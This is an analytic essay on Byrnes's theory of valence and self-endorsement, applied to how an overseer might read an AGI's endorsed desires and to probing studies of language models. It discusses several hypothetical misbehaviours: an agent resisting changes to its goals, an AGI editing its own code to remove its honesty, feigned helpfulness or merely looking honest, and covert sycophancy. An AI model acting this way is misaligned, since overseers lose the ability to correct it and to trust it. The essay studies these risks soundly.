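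Valence has two sources. One is a learned guess, based on the valence of similar past thoughts and on what followed them. If opening an app has often led to a pleasing notification, the thought of opening it becomes appealing. The other source is a set of innate drives, which make pain bad and, when one is hungry, make eating good. Byrnes thinks these drives depend mainly on circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem. The guess becomes the actual valence unless a drive overrides it.

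The salt experiment described earlier shows why a model might need both. The rats' learned guess about the lever should have been negative, yet they jumped on it once they became salt-deficient. Byrnes's explanation is that the lever still made them expect a salty taste, and that an innate drive, which responds to this expectation when the body is short of salt, overrode the guess.

### Why valence is nearer to wanting than to liking

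Valence is how motivating a thought is, whether or not it is pleasant. Byrnes gives the example of someone who feels cold and goes upstairs for a sweater. She doesn't enjoy the climb, but the thought "I'm getting a sweater" has positive valence, or she wouldn't have gone. He thinks pleasure involves a different brain signal, typical of states that people want to stay in and return to. He treats incentive salience as almost the same as positive valence. Cheese, for example, has incentive salience if paying attention to it produces a thought with positive valence.

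Valence also covers cognitive wanting. A rat's response to a cue for sugar and a smoker's plan to drive to a petrol station at midnight both involve positive valence, although they probably depend on dopamine to different degrees. In Byrnes's model, valence is a number that combines all such influences just before the brain keeps or drops a thought.

He says it should seem almost tautological that people do things exactly when the thought of doing them has positive valence. If someone makes a phone call she has been dreading, something about it must have motivated her, even if only the idea of getting it over with. This claim resembles Davidson's principle that people do what they want more. No action could be a counterexample to the claim, so the one to test is that the brain contains a single signal that keeps some thoughts and discards others.

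Valence belongs to thoughts, so an action has no fixed valence of its own. Someone may find the gym appealing when she thinks of keeping her New Year's resolution and unappealing when she thinks of the noise and the cold. She can also think about valence itself. Byrnes proposes that the brain feeds the valence signal back to the part that generates thoughts, which learns to predict it the same way it learns to predict sights and sounds. This lets a smoker think about her craving, and it lets a person imagine wanting something without wanting it now, just as she can imagine being furious while only slightly annoyed.

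### The craving and the thought of having it

The terms ego-syntonic and ego-dystonic come from psychoanalysis. An impulse was ego-syntonic if the patient accepted it as her own and ego-dystonic if she found it alien. Clinicians still use both terms. The intrusive thoughts of someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder are typically ego-dystonic, because she wants to be rid of them. Someone with obsessive-compulsive personality disorder may see her perfectionism as the right way to live, which makes it ego-syntonic.

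Byrnes applies the terms to a smoker who wants to quit in *[Valence series] 2. Valence & Normativity*. When the thought of smoking has positive valence, she smokes. She notices that her urges to smoke keep stopping her from quitting, and the thought "I get urges to smoke" takes on a negative valence. She wants to smoke but doesn't want to want to, and both attitudes come from the same kind of signal applied to different thoughts.

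Her next choice depends on how she thinks about smoking. Byrnes suggests treating the valence of a thought as roughly a weighted average of the valences of its parts, where the weights reflect how much attention each part gets. Suppose the taste and feel of a cigarette are worth +6 to her, and the picture of herself as a smoker is worth −4. If she gives 0.8 of her attention to the sensations and 0.2 to the picture, the valence is:

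(0.8 × 6) + (0.2 × −4) = +4.0

She smokes. If she gives 0.3 to the sensations and 0.7 to the picture, it is:

(0.3 × 6) + (0.7 × −4) = −1.0

She drops the idea. With these invented numbers, the balance tips when the sensations get 0.4 of her attention.

This resembles the weighted sum of taste and health in the dieters' experiment, and it fits the finding that people chose more healthily after a reminder to consider health. But a researcher can't tell from the total what she endorses. A willing smoker might give +4 each to the sensations and the picture of herself. Her total would be +4.0 however she divided her attention, the same as the unwilling smoker's in the first example. To tell them apart, the researcher would need to measure the valence of the self-reflective part separately.

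A thought's valence isn't always a weighted average of the valences of its parts. Someone who hates traffic likes the thought of avoiding traffic, although traffic is part of that thought. Byrnes revised this part of his account in June 2026 and now says that only the learned guess at a thought's valence is roughly an average. When an innate drive overrides that guess, the valence depends on how the drive works. He thinks that someone who plans to avoid traffic may mostly picture clear roads, so the pleasant thought hardly contains traffic. He says he isn't sure of the details.

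The revision also affects the smoker example. If her shame comes from an innate drive that is active as she pictures herself, her valence could be well below −1.0, or below zero even when she is mostly thinking about the taste. The sums above hold only if her dislike of the picture is part of the learned guess.

A reader who had worked in computational neuroscience raised another problem by asking why people worry so much if the brain drops thoughts with negative valence. By the same logic, the smoker should stop thinking "here I am, smoking again" almost as soon as she starts. Byrnes answers that anxiety, like an itch, holds attention involuntarily by a separate mechanism. The smoker might also stay on the subject by turning to a more attractive thought, such as life without the craving. But if her shame is mild and no such thought occurs to her, the model predicts that she will avoid the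 subject. She could then disown her craving but rarely reflect on it.

On this account, her brain stores what it has learned about which thoughts to keep, and this knowledge produces a negative valence each time she pictures herself smoking. Her brain therefore doesn't need to store a judgment about the craving. Until she pictures herself smoking, she has only a disposition to disown it.

### Staying in bed

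Someone lying in bed may say that she wants to get up but can't because her pillow is so soft. In *[Intuitive self-models] 8. Rooting Out Free Will Intuitions* (2024), Byrnes explains this with two thoughts that both have positive valence. The thought "myself getting out of bed" is self-reflective because she is in it, while the thought of the soft pillow is not, because the softness seems to her to be a fact about the pillow.

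Either thought can start her planning. She might promise herself a caffè mocha if she reaches the station early, or look for reasons why five more minutes in bed would do no harm. But Byrnes thinks plans for getting up have an advantage, because elaborate plans require people to think about themselves. To make a deal with herself, she has to predict what will tempt her and when she might give in. If she plans this carefully to stay in bed, she is likely to picture herself lying there, and because that picture has negative valence, she will drop the plan.

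The same thing can happen to a smoker who is trying to quit. She might consider driving to a friend's house because the smell of smoke there would weaken her resolve. To think of this, she has to think about how to defeat her own resolve, and picturing herself doing so puts her off. She could carry out a quick plan, such as taking a cigarette from a colleague's packet, before she pictured herself at all.

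Byrnes explains willpower as a very simple self-reflective plan. A person trying to get out of bed holds the thought of herself getting up so firmly in mind that the pillow can't distract her. To explain why this often fails, he suggests that people have an innate drive against controlling their attention by effort, because doing so shuts out stray thoughts that might be useful. Suppose the thought of getting up has a value of +3. If holding it firmly enough to shut out the pillow subtracts 4, the total is −1 and she gives up. If holding it loosely subtracts 1, the total is +2, but the pillow soon distracts her.

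Kool and colleagues' experiments also suggested that self-control is aversive, though they don't show that Byrnes's proposed drive is the reason. One reader asked why willpower seems to run out and later recover. Byrnes allows the aversion to vary with mood and circumstances, so willpower could recover, but this doesn't explain why it does.

He has an explanation for why she feels that *she* wants to get up while the pillow holds her back. He thinks most people intuitively believe in an inner agent, which he calls the Active Self, and credit it with their appealing self-reflective thoughts. The pull of the pillow comes without such a thought, so it seems to come from outside. In his view, nothing in the brain corresponds to the Active Self.

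The smoker who buys enough cigarettes every Friday to last the weekend is harder to explain. She hates this routine, but she plans it days ahead, which requires predicting her own craving. Byrnes says that when someone plans skilfully towards a goal, the thought of themselves achieving it almost certainly has positive valence. That may be true here, since "myself, not desperate for a cigarette on Sunday" is an attractive thought. But this means a self-reflective thought can have positive valence even though she disowns the desire it serves. If endorsement is the valence of a self-reflective thought, Byrnes needs to specify which thought.

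The smoker nursing her father is a similarly hard case. "Myself, calm at his bedside" may have positive valence for her, and "myself, craving again" negative valence. The model can account for her mixed feelings but, like the philosophers' competing definitions, it doesn't settle whether she endorses smoking.

### What people say they value

Byrnes argues in *Valence & Normativity* that people's statements about their values depend more on self-image than their actions do. When a smoker tells a friend that she is going to quit, the plan she is carrying out at that moment is only to say so. Speaking makes her think about how her friend will react, so she pays most attention to her self-image and very little to going without cigarettes, which is still in the future.

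Suppose that seeing herself as someone who quits is worth +5 to her and going without cigarettes is worth −6. While she talks to her friend, 0.9 of her attention is on her image:

(0.9 × 5) + (0.1 × −6) = +3.9

After dinner, when she would normally smoke, only 0.3 is:

(0.3 × 5) + (0.7 × −6) = −2.7

Someone who announces that she will quit, and then doesn't, may not have been lying. Byrnes thinks self-image influences what people say they will do even when they fully intend to do it. He thinks it also influences what people say to themselves, so making a questionnaire anonymous wouldn't remove the effect.

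Byrnes is happy to define someone's values as whatever that person says they are when asked, with rare exceptions such as deliberate jokes. Such values may have little influence on what the person does, but Byrnes expects them to have other effects. For example, a man who values being a good friend but is a bad one should feel guilty, deny it, make excuses or avoid thinking about it. If he does none of these, Byrnes concludes that being a good friend was never one of his values. This test could help check a smoker's report that she disowns her craving, but only weakly, because avoiding the subject can look the same as not caring about it.

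### The two-systems view

Many people think that urges and endorsed desires come from different parts of the brain. On this view, a hunger striker's desire to eat comes from old, innate machinery, and her desire for freedom comes from reason or from the cortex, which learns. Byrnes reports that the neuroscience writer and entrepreneur Jeff Hawkins relies on a similar distinction when he dismisses the risk of human extinction from AGI.

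Byrnes thinks both desires depend on learning and ultimately come from innate drives. The hunger striker had to learn what freedom is, but learning to predict the world can't by itself explain why she cares about freedom rather than, say, ironing banknotes. At some point something must simply have felt good or bad to her. He compares this to MuZero, a program that learned to play board games from the rewards it received. If its programmers had set every reward to zero, it would have kept making random moves forever.

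This argument shows that a learner needs some source of value to start from. It doesn't show which innate drives led to the hunger striker's love of freedom, or that the connection is simple. But the smoker's case supports Byrnes against the two-systems view. Nobody is born wanting cigarettes, so her craving depends on learning just as her wish to quit does.

### Approval Reward

Byrnes has changed his mind about where the valence of self-reflective thoughts comes from. In 2023, he gave the example of a smoker who disliked her urge to smoke because it stopped her from quitting. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), he attributes most attitudes of this kind to a single innate drive he calls Approval Reward.

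The drive works most strongly when two people are paying attention to each other. Each feels good if the other seems pleased and bad if the other seems displeased. Byrnes thinks the drive also responds to imagined approval, so a person can feel proud or ashamed when she is alone. Picturing oneself from the outside is closely connected with imagining how one looks to others, so self-reflective thoughts tend to feel good when they involve something other people would admire.

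He concludes that people's endorsed desires are roughly those that would impress their friends and the people they look up to. Suppose someone enjoys both reading in bed and walking alone. If her friends admire walkers and laugh at bookworms, she will probably regard walking as what she really wants and reading as a bad habit. If her friends admired learning instead, she might think the opposite.

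Approval Reward responds to a person's own thoughts. She can't hide a shameful desire from it, so it can make her ashamed of the desire itself, even if she never acts on it. An ordinary reward for good behaviour would not have this effect. If an engineer secretly pressed a reward button whenever he noticed a robot following the rules, Byrnes expects the robot would learn to want him to notice it following them. It would have no reason to care about its motives as long as he couldn't detect them.

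The theory also fits Huckleberry Finn well. Huck's conscience reflects what the adults around him would approve of, and he sees his decision to protect Jim as weakness. On Byrnes's account, we should expect this if Huck's concern for Jim comes from another source, such as sympathy.

### An agent without it

Byrnes expects an agent without Approval Reward to judge its own desires only by what they lead to. If it wants to cure cancer, it will want to keep wanting this until it succeeds, because the desire makes a cure more likely. A person may welcome the thought that her values will change as she grows older, but this agent would try to prevent such a change. Thinking about its desires would help it satisfy them but would rarely lead it to disown one.

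Byrnes also tentatively expects conflicting desires to make little difference here. Suppose an agent has ten hours to divide between two projects, and the value it places on the result is log x + log y, where x and y are the hours it spends on each. This is the same as log(xy), so the agent does best with five hours on each, because 5 × 5 is larger than the product of any other split, such as 9 × 1. If it stopped wanting the second project, it would spend all ten hours on the first. That outcome is terrible by its current values, so it keeps both desires.

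But Byrnes's 2023 example of a smoker seems to show that an agent can disown a desire without Approval Reward. A smoker living alone on an island, who doesn't care what anyone thinks, could dislike her craving only because she fears emphysema and the craving keeps making her smoke. Byrnes can accept this, since he says only that people's attitudes to their own desires *mostly* come from approval.

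He could add that her craving and her fear of illness obstruct each other. The craving makes her smoke when she wants to be healthy, but the fear also spoils her cigarettes. If getting in the way were all that mattered, she would have as much reason to disown the fear as the craving. In ordinary life, approval could break the tie, because people admire those who quit, but on the island something else would have to break it. Perhaps the fear has an advantage because it persists after the craving has passed, and so has more time to influence her plans. If that is enough to make her side with the fear, approval is less important than Byrnes thinks.

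Byrnes expects that an AGI built around reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, will lack Approval Reward unless its programmers deliberately include it, and he says nobody yet knows how to do that. Today's language models often behave as though they had something like it, which he attributes to their training on human writing.

### The authority of endorsement

Watson objected to Frankfurt that a desire about a desire is just one more desire. Byrnes in effect agrees, since on his account the smoker's wish to be rid of her craving has no special standing. He argues that it seems special because it supports better planning and because she attributes it to her Active Self. A critic could reply that this explains the influence of endorsement but not its authority. If the smoker learned that she disowns her craving only because her friends look down on smokers, she might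 reasonably wonder whether to keep disowning it.

Byrnes thinks careful reflection consists of further thoughts, each with its own immediate valence, and is not a different kind of judgement. He says wanting justice for the oppressed and wanting to sit down after standing too long are fundamentally the same kind of state. But he denies that this is a reason to sit down instead of seeking justice. People still have to decide what to do, and they can only decide using the motives they have.

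This is a fair reply to someone who fears that the theory makes all choices pointless, but it doesn't help the smoker decide whether her friends' contempt is a good reason to disown her craving. She could think about it further, and each thought would have a valence, but nothing in the model would help her judge which valences to trust. So Byrnes explains away the idea that endorsement has authority merely because of the part of the mind it comes from, but leaves open whether some endorsements are better justified than others. An experimenter doesn't need to settle that to find out what people endorse, but Watson would say it was the important question.

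### Private ideals

People sometimes hold ideals that nobody around them shares. Byrnes suggests that the people who would approve may be elsewhere, for example in films or history books, or that those who hold such ideals may have come to admire independence itself. One reader of the 2025 post reported that after replacing the imagined person whose approval mattered with a fictional character they chose, they began to feel proud of acting in their own interest, which had almost never happened before.

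The report is some evidence that imagined approval can change what people endorse. However, it comes from one anonymous person who couldn't tell which part of the experience caused the change. People may also choose their approvers based on values they already hold. If a woman admires a historical figure because he was honest, she seems to have valued honesty already, so his imagined approval can't be the source of that ideal. Byrnes acknowledges that what people endorse also affects whom they admire.

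Another reader complained that the concept of Approval Reward has no clear limits. Byrnes uses it to explain why people save for a car, because they feel proud while saving. The reader thought other drives explained this better, and couldn't see what Approval Reward predicted that an alternative would not. A third reader pointed to motives such as curiosity, aesthetic appreciation and the wish to be known by others rather than approved of. Someone else replied that psychologists already accept that people and animals find social reward motivating, and that the real question is how much of human motivation it explains. This reply is a good defence of the drive's existence, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that the drive accounts for most of what people endorse.

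A researcher could make the claim easier to refute by identifying the approvers in advance. Participants would name the people they most admire, living or dead, and say how each would regard a list of desires. Some weeks later, they would say which of these desires they endorsed in themselves. Byrnes's account predicts a close match between the two sets of answers. If many participants endorsed desires that they expected everyone they had named to despise, that would be strong evidence against the account.

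A match alone wouldn't show that approval was the cause, because people may admire those who share their ideals. To test this, the researcher could truthfully tell some participants that someone they admire disapproves of one of their harmless habits for a silly reason, such as a superstition. The disapproval would give them no evidence that the habit was bad. If they still began to disown the habit, the disapproval itself would probably be the cause.

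### People who may lack the drive

Byrnes thinks that Approval Reward is very weak in sociopaths, people who show little guilt or concern for others. When a reader asked what desires sociopaths would have about their own desires, Byrnes first replied that he didn't know. In May 2026 he added that the answer made a great deal of sense in his model. He now connects weak Approval Reward with reports that some sociopaths lack a stable sense of who they are. He made this connection after hearing the reports, so it doesn't count as a successful prediction.

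He also allows for sociopaths who seek status. He distinguishes prestige, which depends on admiration, from dominance, which depends on fear, and attributes the desire for dominance to a separate drive. Sociopaths could also pursue prestige as a means to something else. This is plausible, but then we can't tell from their ambition whether they care about approval for its own sake.

A better test would compare smokers who have equally strong cravings but score high or low on measures of sociopathic traits. If Byrnes is right, the high scorers should be less likely to be ashamed of their craving, and those who wish to be rid of it should mainly cite expense and illness. If the high scorers disowned their cravings as often as other smokers did, approval would probably not be the main source of endorsement in this case. Researchers would have to check the answers against other evidence, since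 some sociopaths are skilled at saying what people want to hear.

### How much is conjecture

The salt experiment and the food studies support some of Byrnes's assumptions, but their results also fit other theories. Much less evidence supports the claims that matter most for endorsement: that one signal evaluates every thought, that the thought of oneself having a desire gets its valence the same way as any other thought, and that this valence comes mainly from approval.

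In *Rooting Out Free Will Intuitions*, Byrnes says he has almost no direct evidence about human social instincts. He believes they depend mainly on tiny clusters of cells in the hypothalamus and brainstem, packed too closely for fMRI or EEG to distinguish. Researchers know more about the same regions in rodents, but he thinks human social instincts differ from those of rodents in important ways. He therefore looks for clues in unusual human experiences, such as hypnosis and hearing voices. As far as he knows, nobody has tried to measure the signal that would make effortful attention unpleasant.

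For the same reason, the experiment with willing and unwilling smokers proposed earlier would test Byrnes's account only indirectly. Researchers would look for the value of self-reflective thoughts in the vmPFC, whereas Byrnes places the learned guess in the striatum and the circuits that can override it in the hypothalamus and brainstem. If vmPFC activity predicted which smokers disowned their craving, that would support his view that endorsement is a kind of valuation. If it didn't, he could argue that the valuation happens in those other regions.

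## Reading endorsement out of an artificial agent

An overseer who wanted to know what a brain-like AGI endorsed could inspect it more easily than a neuroscientist can inspect a smoker's brain. Byrnes expects such an AGI to have a world model, which contains its concepts, and a learned value function, which estimates how good each thought is. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, he writes that programmers might be unable to interpret either one, but would know where each was stored in memory. If his account of valence is right, the value function would contain information about which desires the agent endorsed.

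### A procedure

Suppose the AGI runs experiments for a chemistry laboratory, and its overseer wants to know whether it endorses its desire to report its own mistakes. She could:

1. find the relevant concepts in the world model, such as "my supervisor knows about the mistake"
2. read the value of a plan that involves them, such as reporting today's mistake
3. read the value of the matching self-reflective thought, "myself, wanting to report mistakes"
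4. compare the signs, since two positive values suggest an endorsed desire, while a positive plan with a negative self-reflective thought suggests a disowned one
5. repeat the readings with the plan and the thought described in other ways
6. let the AGI deliberate about the desire, then read the values again.

This procedure is an inference from Byrnes's theory, and he has not proposed it as a whole. He proposed the first step for a different purpose in *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI* (2023), where he suggests finding an AGI's concept of "human flourishing" and setting its value extremely high instead of reading it. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), he wrote that he had become more pessimistic about this plan.

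No brain-like AGI exists to test the procedure on. Researchers have tried something like the second step on language models, but no published work appears to have compared the value an agent assigns to a plan with the value it assigns to the thought of itself wanting that plan.

### A case with numbers

Suppose "my supervisor knows about the mistake" has a value of +6 and "repeating a day's work" has a value of −2. When the AGI considers reporting a mistake, three quarters of its attention is on the supervisor. On Byrnes's rough rule, the learned value of a thought is the average value of its parts, weighted by attention:

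(0.75 × 6) + (0.25 × −2) = +4.0

The AGI reports the mistake. The overseer then reads the value of "myself, always wanting to report mistakes". The supervisor is part of this thought too, but most of the AGI's attention is on "myself, held back from finishing my work", which has a value of −5:

(0.2 × 6) + (0.8 × −5) = −2.8

So the AGI acts on a desire that it seems to disown. But if the overseer describes the same desire as that of "myself, a careful chemist", and this has a value of +4, the result is:

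(0.2 × 6) + (0.8 × 4) = +4.4

Byrnes expects conflicts like this, because an agent won't have worked out how all its concepts relate to each other. The overseer should therefore record how the AGI describes its desire when nobody prompts it. If the AGI thinks of itself as held back 90 times out of 100, the −2.8 is a better guide than the +4.4.

### How the readings could mislead

The overseer might find the wrong concept. Byrnes suggests identifying "human flourishing" by recording which artificial neurons are active when someone says those words in a video. But those neurons might instead represent "a person saying 'human flourishing' in a video". He would check by studying when else the neurons are active and what they connect to.

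Self-reflective thoughts are harder to identify. To label the thought "I am being helpful", the overseer would have to find a time when the AGI was sincerely helpful, and she couldn't tell this from its actions if it had a reason to pretend. Byrnes calls this the first-person problem. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he adds that "coming across as honest" is probably easier to learn than "honesty", because people react immediately to how an agent comes across. If the overseer mistook the first concept for the second, an AGI that only enjoyed looking honest would seem to endorse being honest.

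Even when the concept is the right one, its value is only a rule of thumb. Byrnes points out that people assign a positive value to the moon, although it is neither an action nor a situation they can bring about. Concepts can also gain value by being useful. Someone whose to-do lists have helped her achieve other things will come to like the thought of making one, and the learning algorithm doesn't mark this value as derived from those other things. The +6 for the supervisor knowing might therefore mean only that reporting mistakes has led to good results so far.

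The learned value can also differ from the value that controls the AGI's behaviour. In the salt experiment, the rats' learned guess about the lever would have read as negative just before they jumped on it. The AGI's programmers might give it an innate aversion to displeasing people, which could override the +4.0 when the supervisor looked tired. The overseer would also need to read the innate signal, in the circumstances where the AGI would act.

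Byrnes suggested a design that would make this easier. The AGI would learn a few dozen separate assessments of each plan, such as how likely it was to lead to eating, and a simple formula would combine them according to the AGI's current needs. An overseer could read both the assessments and the formula. One assessment might predict what people the AGI admires would think of it for having a particular desire. Byrnes likes the general idea but says he has no great plan for which assessments to include.

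Another danger is that the overseer reads the value of a thought the AGI never has. She could activate "myself" and "wanting to report mistakes" together and get −2.8, even if the AGI had never combined them. The number would then measure at most a disposition, and perhaps not even that, because the AGI might never reach the thought by its own reasoning, or might drop it too quickly for it to affect any plan.

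Deliberation could bring the thought to mind, but it could also change the reading. Suppose the AGI remembers an unreported mistake that ruined a month of work. The value of being held back rises from −5 to −1, and the self-reflective thought becomes slightly positive:

(0.2 × 6) + (0.8 × −1) = +0.4

Both readings were accurate when the overseer took them. To find out why they differ, she could use the distinction in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* between learning how the world works and learning what to want. Learning that Kampala is the capital of Uganda doesn't change a person's desires, but trying a new activity and loving it does. The overseer could switch off learning what to want while the AGI deliberated. If the reading still changed, the AGI must have noticed new facts or attended to different ones.

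She could also save a copy of the AGI before asking it anything, then restore that copy and ask again in a different order or with different wording, as often as she liked. People can give a first answer only once, so several of the tests for a stored verdict would be much easier with the AGI than with people.

### Good motives that an agent disowns

If the first reading in the chemistry example were right, the AGI would be honest about its mistakes but wish it weren't. Byrnes has said he certainly wouldn't want an AGI to regard its good motives as ego-dystonic. He considers this failure likely and harmful enough to deserve attention separately from the problem of giving an AGI good motives.

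The agent in the last section that wanted to cure cancer would try to keep its desires from changing. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes treats this as only a strong default, because an agent's other desires can lead it to accept a change or even seek one. An AGI that disliked its own honesty would have such a desire. It might be able to act on that desire by altering its own code or learning rate, whereas a smoker who disowns her craving has to rely on patches and willpower.

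There is a reply to this worry. The AGI would judge a plan to delete its honesty by its current values, and honesty is still one of them. If the thought of the supervisor *not* knowing about mistakes has a value of −6, and the thought of no longer being held back has a value of +5, then with equal attention to each, the plan scores:

(0.5 × −6) + (0.5 × 5) = −0.5

The AGI rejects the plan. But if it gives 0.8 of its attention to no longer being held back, the plan scores +2.8. The AGI would have to reject the plan every time it came up, since it would need to carry it out only once. The reply is therefore more reassuring about an AGI that rarely thinks about its own motives than about one that often does.

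An agent that took pride in its honesty should be safer. In *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026), Byrnes imagines Alex, who admires Hugh and knows that Hugh values honesty. Alex would love Hugh's approval, but he wouldn't win it by tricking Hugh into thinking he was honest. As soon as Alex considers the trick, he imagines Hugh being appalled, which makes the plan unattractive even if the real Hugh would never find out. Byrnes hopes that something similar might keep an AGI from deceiving its supervisors, but says he doesn't yet have a plan to bring it about.

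In *Notes on technical alignment*, Byrnes describes two ways people come to be proud of a desire. A man might become a proud wine connoisseur because people he admires love wine. Or he might already love wine, come to admire other people who love it, and then be proud of being like them. Byrnes leaves open whether programmers could create a third way by finding the relevant concepts in an AGI and intervening. If they tried, they would need something like the sixth step of the procedure to check whether the AGI still endorsed the desire after thinking about it.

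### Probing language models for preferences

Today's language models lack the separate value function that this procedure relies on. Each is a single network, trained first to predict text and then to be a useful assistant. Byrnes says his 2023 plan is probably irrelevant to AI that works very differently from the brain. Researchers can still look for preferences in a language model with a probe, a simple formula that predicts something from the network's internal activity.

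Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, studied Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. They had each model choose which of two tasks to complete, drawing the pairs from a pool of 6,000 tasks that included maths problems, coding and harmful requests. They used these choices to calculate a score for how much the model preferred each task. They then trained a probe to predict the scores from the model's activity at the end of the task's text, and tested it on tasks not used in training.

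| | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the probe's predictions and preference scores, new tasks | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| The same, for topics left out of the probe's training | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Gap between the probe's scores for true and false statements, in standard deviations | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| Effect on choices of adding the probe's pattern to the model's activity | Very large | No similar effect |

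The probe might have been detecting what a task was about instead of how much the model preferred it. To test this, Gilg and colleagues had the models play an "evil" character and compared 500 harmful tasks with harmless ones on the same topics. When Gemma acted as its usual self, the probe scored harmful tasks 4.52 points lower than harmless ones. When Gemma played the evil character, the probe scored them 1.15 points higher. A second probe, trained on the output of a program that represents only the content of text, scored harmful tasks lower in both cases.

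The researchers then added the probe's pattern to Gemma's activity for one task and subtracted it from the activity for the other. Depending on which task got the addition, Gemma chose the first task about 1% or 99% of the time. Random patterns of the same strength had no effect. This result is evidence that the pattern helps determine what Gemma chooses, and it is much stronger evidence than a correlation.

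Qwen's choices didn't respond in the same way, so a probe that predicts preferences well may still fail to control them. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) similarly found, for truthfulness and sentiment, that the pattern that best detected a concept was not the one that best changed the model's behaviour in 59 of 60 combinations of model, concept and network layer. The best pattern for reading an agent's endorsement may therefore not be the best one for changing it.

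How well a probe predicts preferences also depends on which character the model is playing. The evil character's preferences had a slight negative correlation with Gemma's usual ones (−0.15), yet the probe trained on the usual ones still predicted them to some extent (0.24). But when researchers trained Qwen itself to behave as a sadist, the probe for its usual preferences essentially failed to predict its new ones. A readout that worked on a helpful assistant might therefore fail after further training, which is when an overseer might most need it.

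These preference scores come from choices, so they can't show whether a model approves of its own preferences, just as goal value couldn't in the dieters' experiment. Researchers could try the probe on sentences about the model itself, such as "I like helping people with maths". But the probe also gives higher scores to true statements, so a sentence like this might score highly just because the model represented it as true. Researchers would need to compare it with equally true sentences about preferences that the model had no reason to approve of.

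### Stated values and choices

Other researchers have compared what models say they value with what they choose. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) borrows the economists' distinction between stated and revealed preferences, and notes that people's stated preferences tend to reflect their ideals or what is socially desirable. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) calls models' stated values the ones they "endorse".

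Researchers had 24 models compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, two at a time. The models also chose between actions in 3,000 dilemmas where these values conflicted. The researchers ranked each model's values by both methods and calculated the correlation between the rankings, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

When the models had to pick a side in both the questions about values and the dilemmas, the correlation varied widely and was about 0.2 for Llama-3.1-405B. When they could also call two values equal or say that the answer depended on the circumstances, but still had to choose in the dilemmas, Llama's correlation rose to about 0.7. When they could stay neutral in both tasks, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because they took sides too rarely to produce a reliable ranking. They gave neutral answers to the questions about values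 between 48% and 100% of the time.

A researcher could therefore conclude that a model acts on its stated values or that it ignores them, depending on which answers she allowed. Similarly, people ranked gambles differently when they chose between them than when they priced them. Reminding models of their stated rankings before the dilemmas rarely brought their choices closer to those rankings, and it consistently moved the Claude models' choices further away.

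*Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) tested a simpler reminder by naming the values behind each action in a set of everyday dilemmas. Models trained to follow human preferences usually kept their original choices more often than models without that training. Larger models in two families also tended to be more consistent. This consistency suggests that the models' choices already reflected the named values to some degree, though a model could also keep its choice for other reasons.

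Ranking truthfulness above privacy is different from endorsing one's own desire to be truthful. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) offers a better starting point for studying endorsement. It reports three experiments in which 20 models chose between tasks and then had to perform them. The models avoided tedious work. They also avoided questions where an honest answer would be helpful but unwelcome, which the study calls covert sycophancy. A model might disown this preference if a researcher pointed it out.

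### Asking a model what it endorses

Anthropic has asked its Claude models directly whether they endorse Claude's constitution, a document that describes how the company wants them to think and behave. *Claude's Constitution*, an independent summary of this part of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, says that the company showed four models the full constitution and asked each one 25 times whether it endorsed the document.

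Mythos Preview said yes in its first sentence all 25 times. Opus 4.6 also endorsed the document consistently, but only after discussing tensions in it. Sonnet 4.6 explicitly endorsed it in 12 of 25 answers, and Haiku 4.5 in 4 of 25. The remaining answers weren't necessarily rejections. Anthropic also reports that a later model, Opus 4.8, generally endorses its constitution but has reservations about the section on corrigibility (accepting human correction).

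These answers are at least about endorsement. But Anthropic trains its models to behave as the constitution describes, so a model might have learned to approve of the constitution the same way it learned to be polite. As with people, Mythos Preview's consistent answers don't show that it had reached a verdict before it was asked.

To interpret such answers, researchers would need to know whether a model's reports about itself correspond to anything inside it. *Model Welfare*, another summary of the Mythos Preview report, says that the model's stated preferences correlated with readings from emotion probes, which are designed to detect activity that represents concepts such as fear or joy. Gilg and colleagues describe earlier work that found such patterns for 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and showed that these patterns affect what the model writes.

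The correlation in Mythos Preview modestly supports the model's self-reports. A cruel request might both activate the model's concept of disgust and lead it to say that it would rather not help, without the statement depending on the activation. Even an accurate report of a preference would not show whether the model endorsed having it.

None of these studies appears to separate what a model endorses from what it prefers. Researchers could do this by adapting the experiment proposed earlier for willing and unwilling smokers, using pairs of tasks that a model chooses equally often but judges differently. For example, it might avoid giving unwelcome feedback as reliably as it avoids sorting long lists, but say it would rather not have the first preference and has no objection to the second.

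Researchers could strengthen the preference of a model like Gemma for a task by changing the model's internal activity without telling it. They would then ask, in separate conversations, how much it wanted to do the task and whether it approved of wanting to. If only the first answer changed, the model would be reporting its preference separately from its attitude to that preference. If its choices changed but neither answer did, its reports would be a poor guide to what it wanted, and there would be little reason to trust them about what it endorsed.
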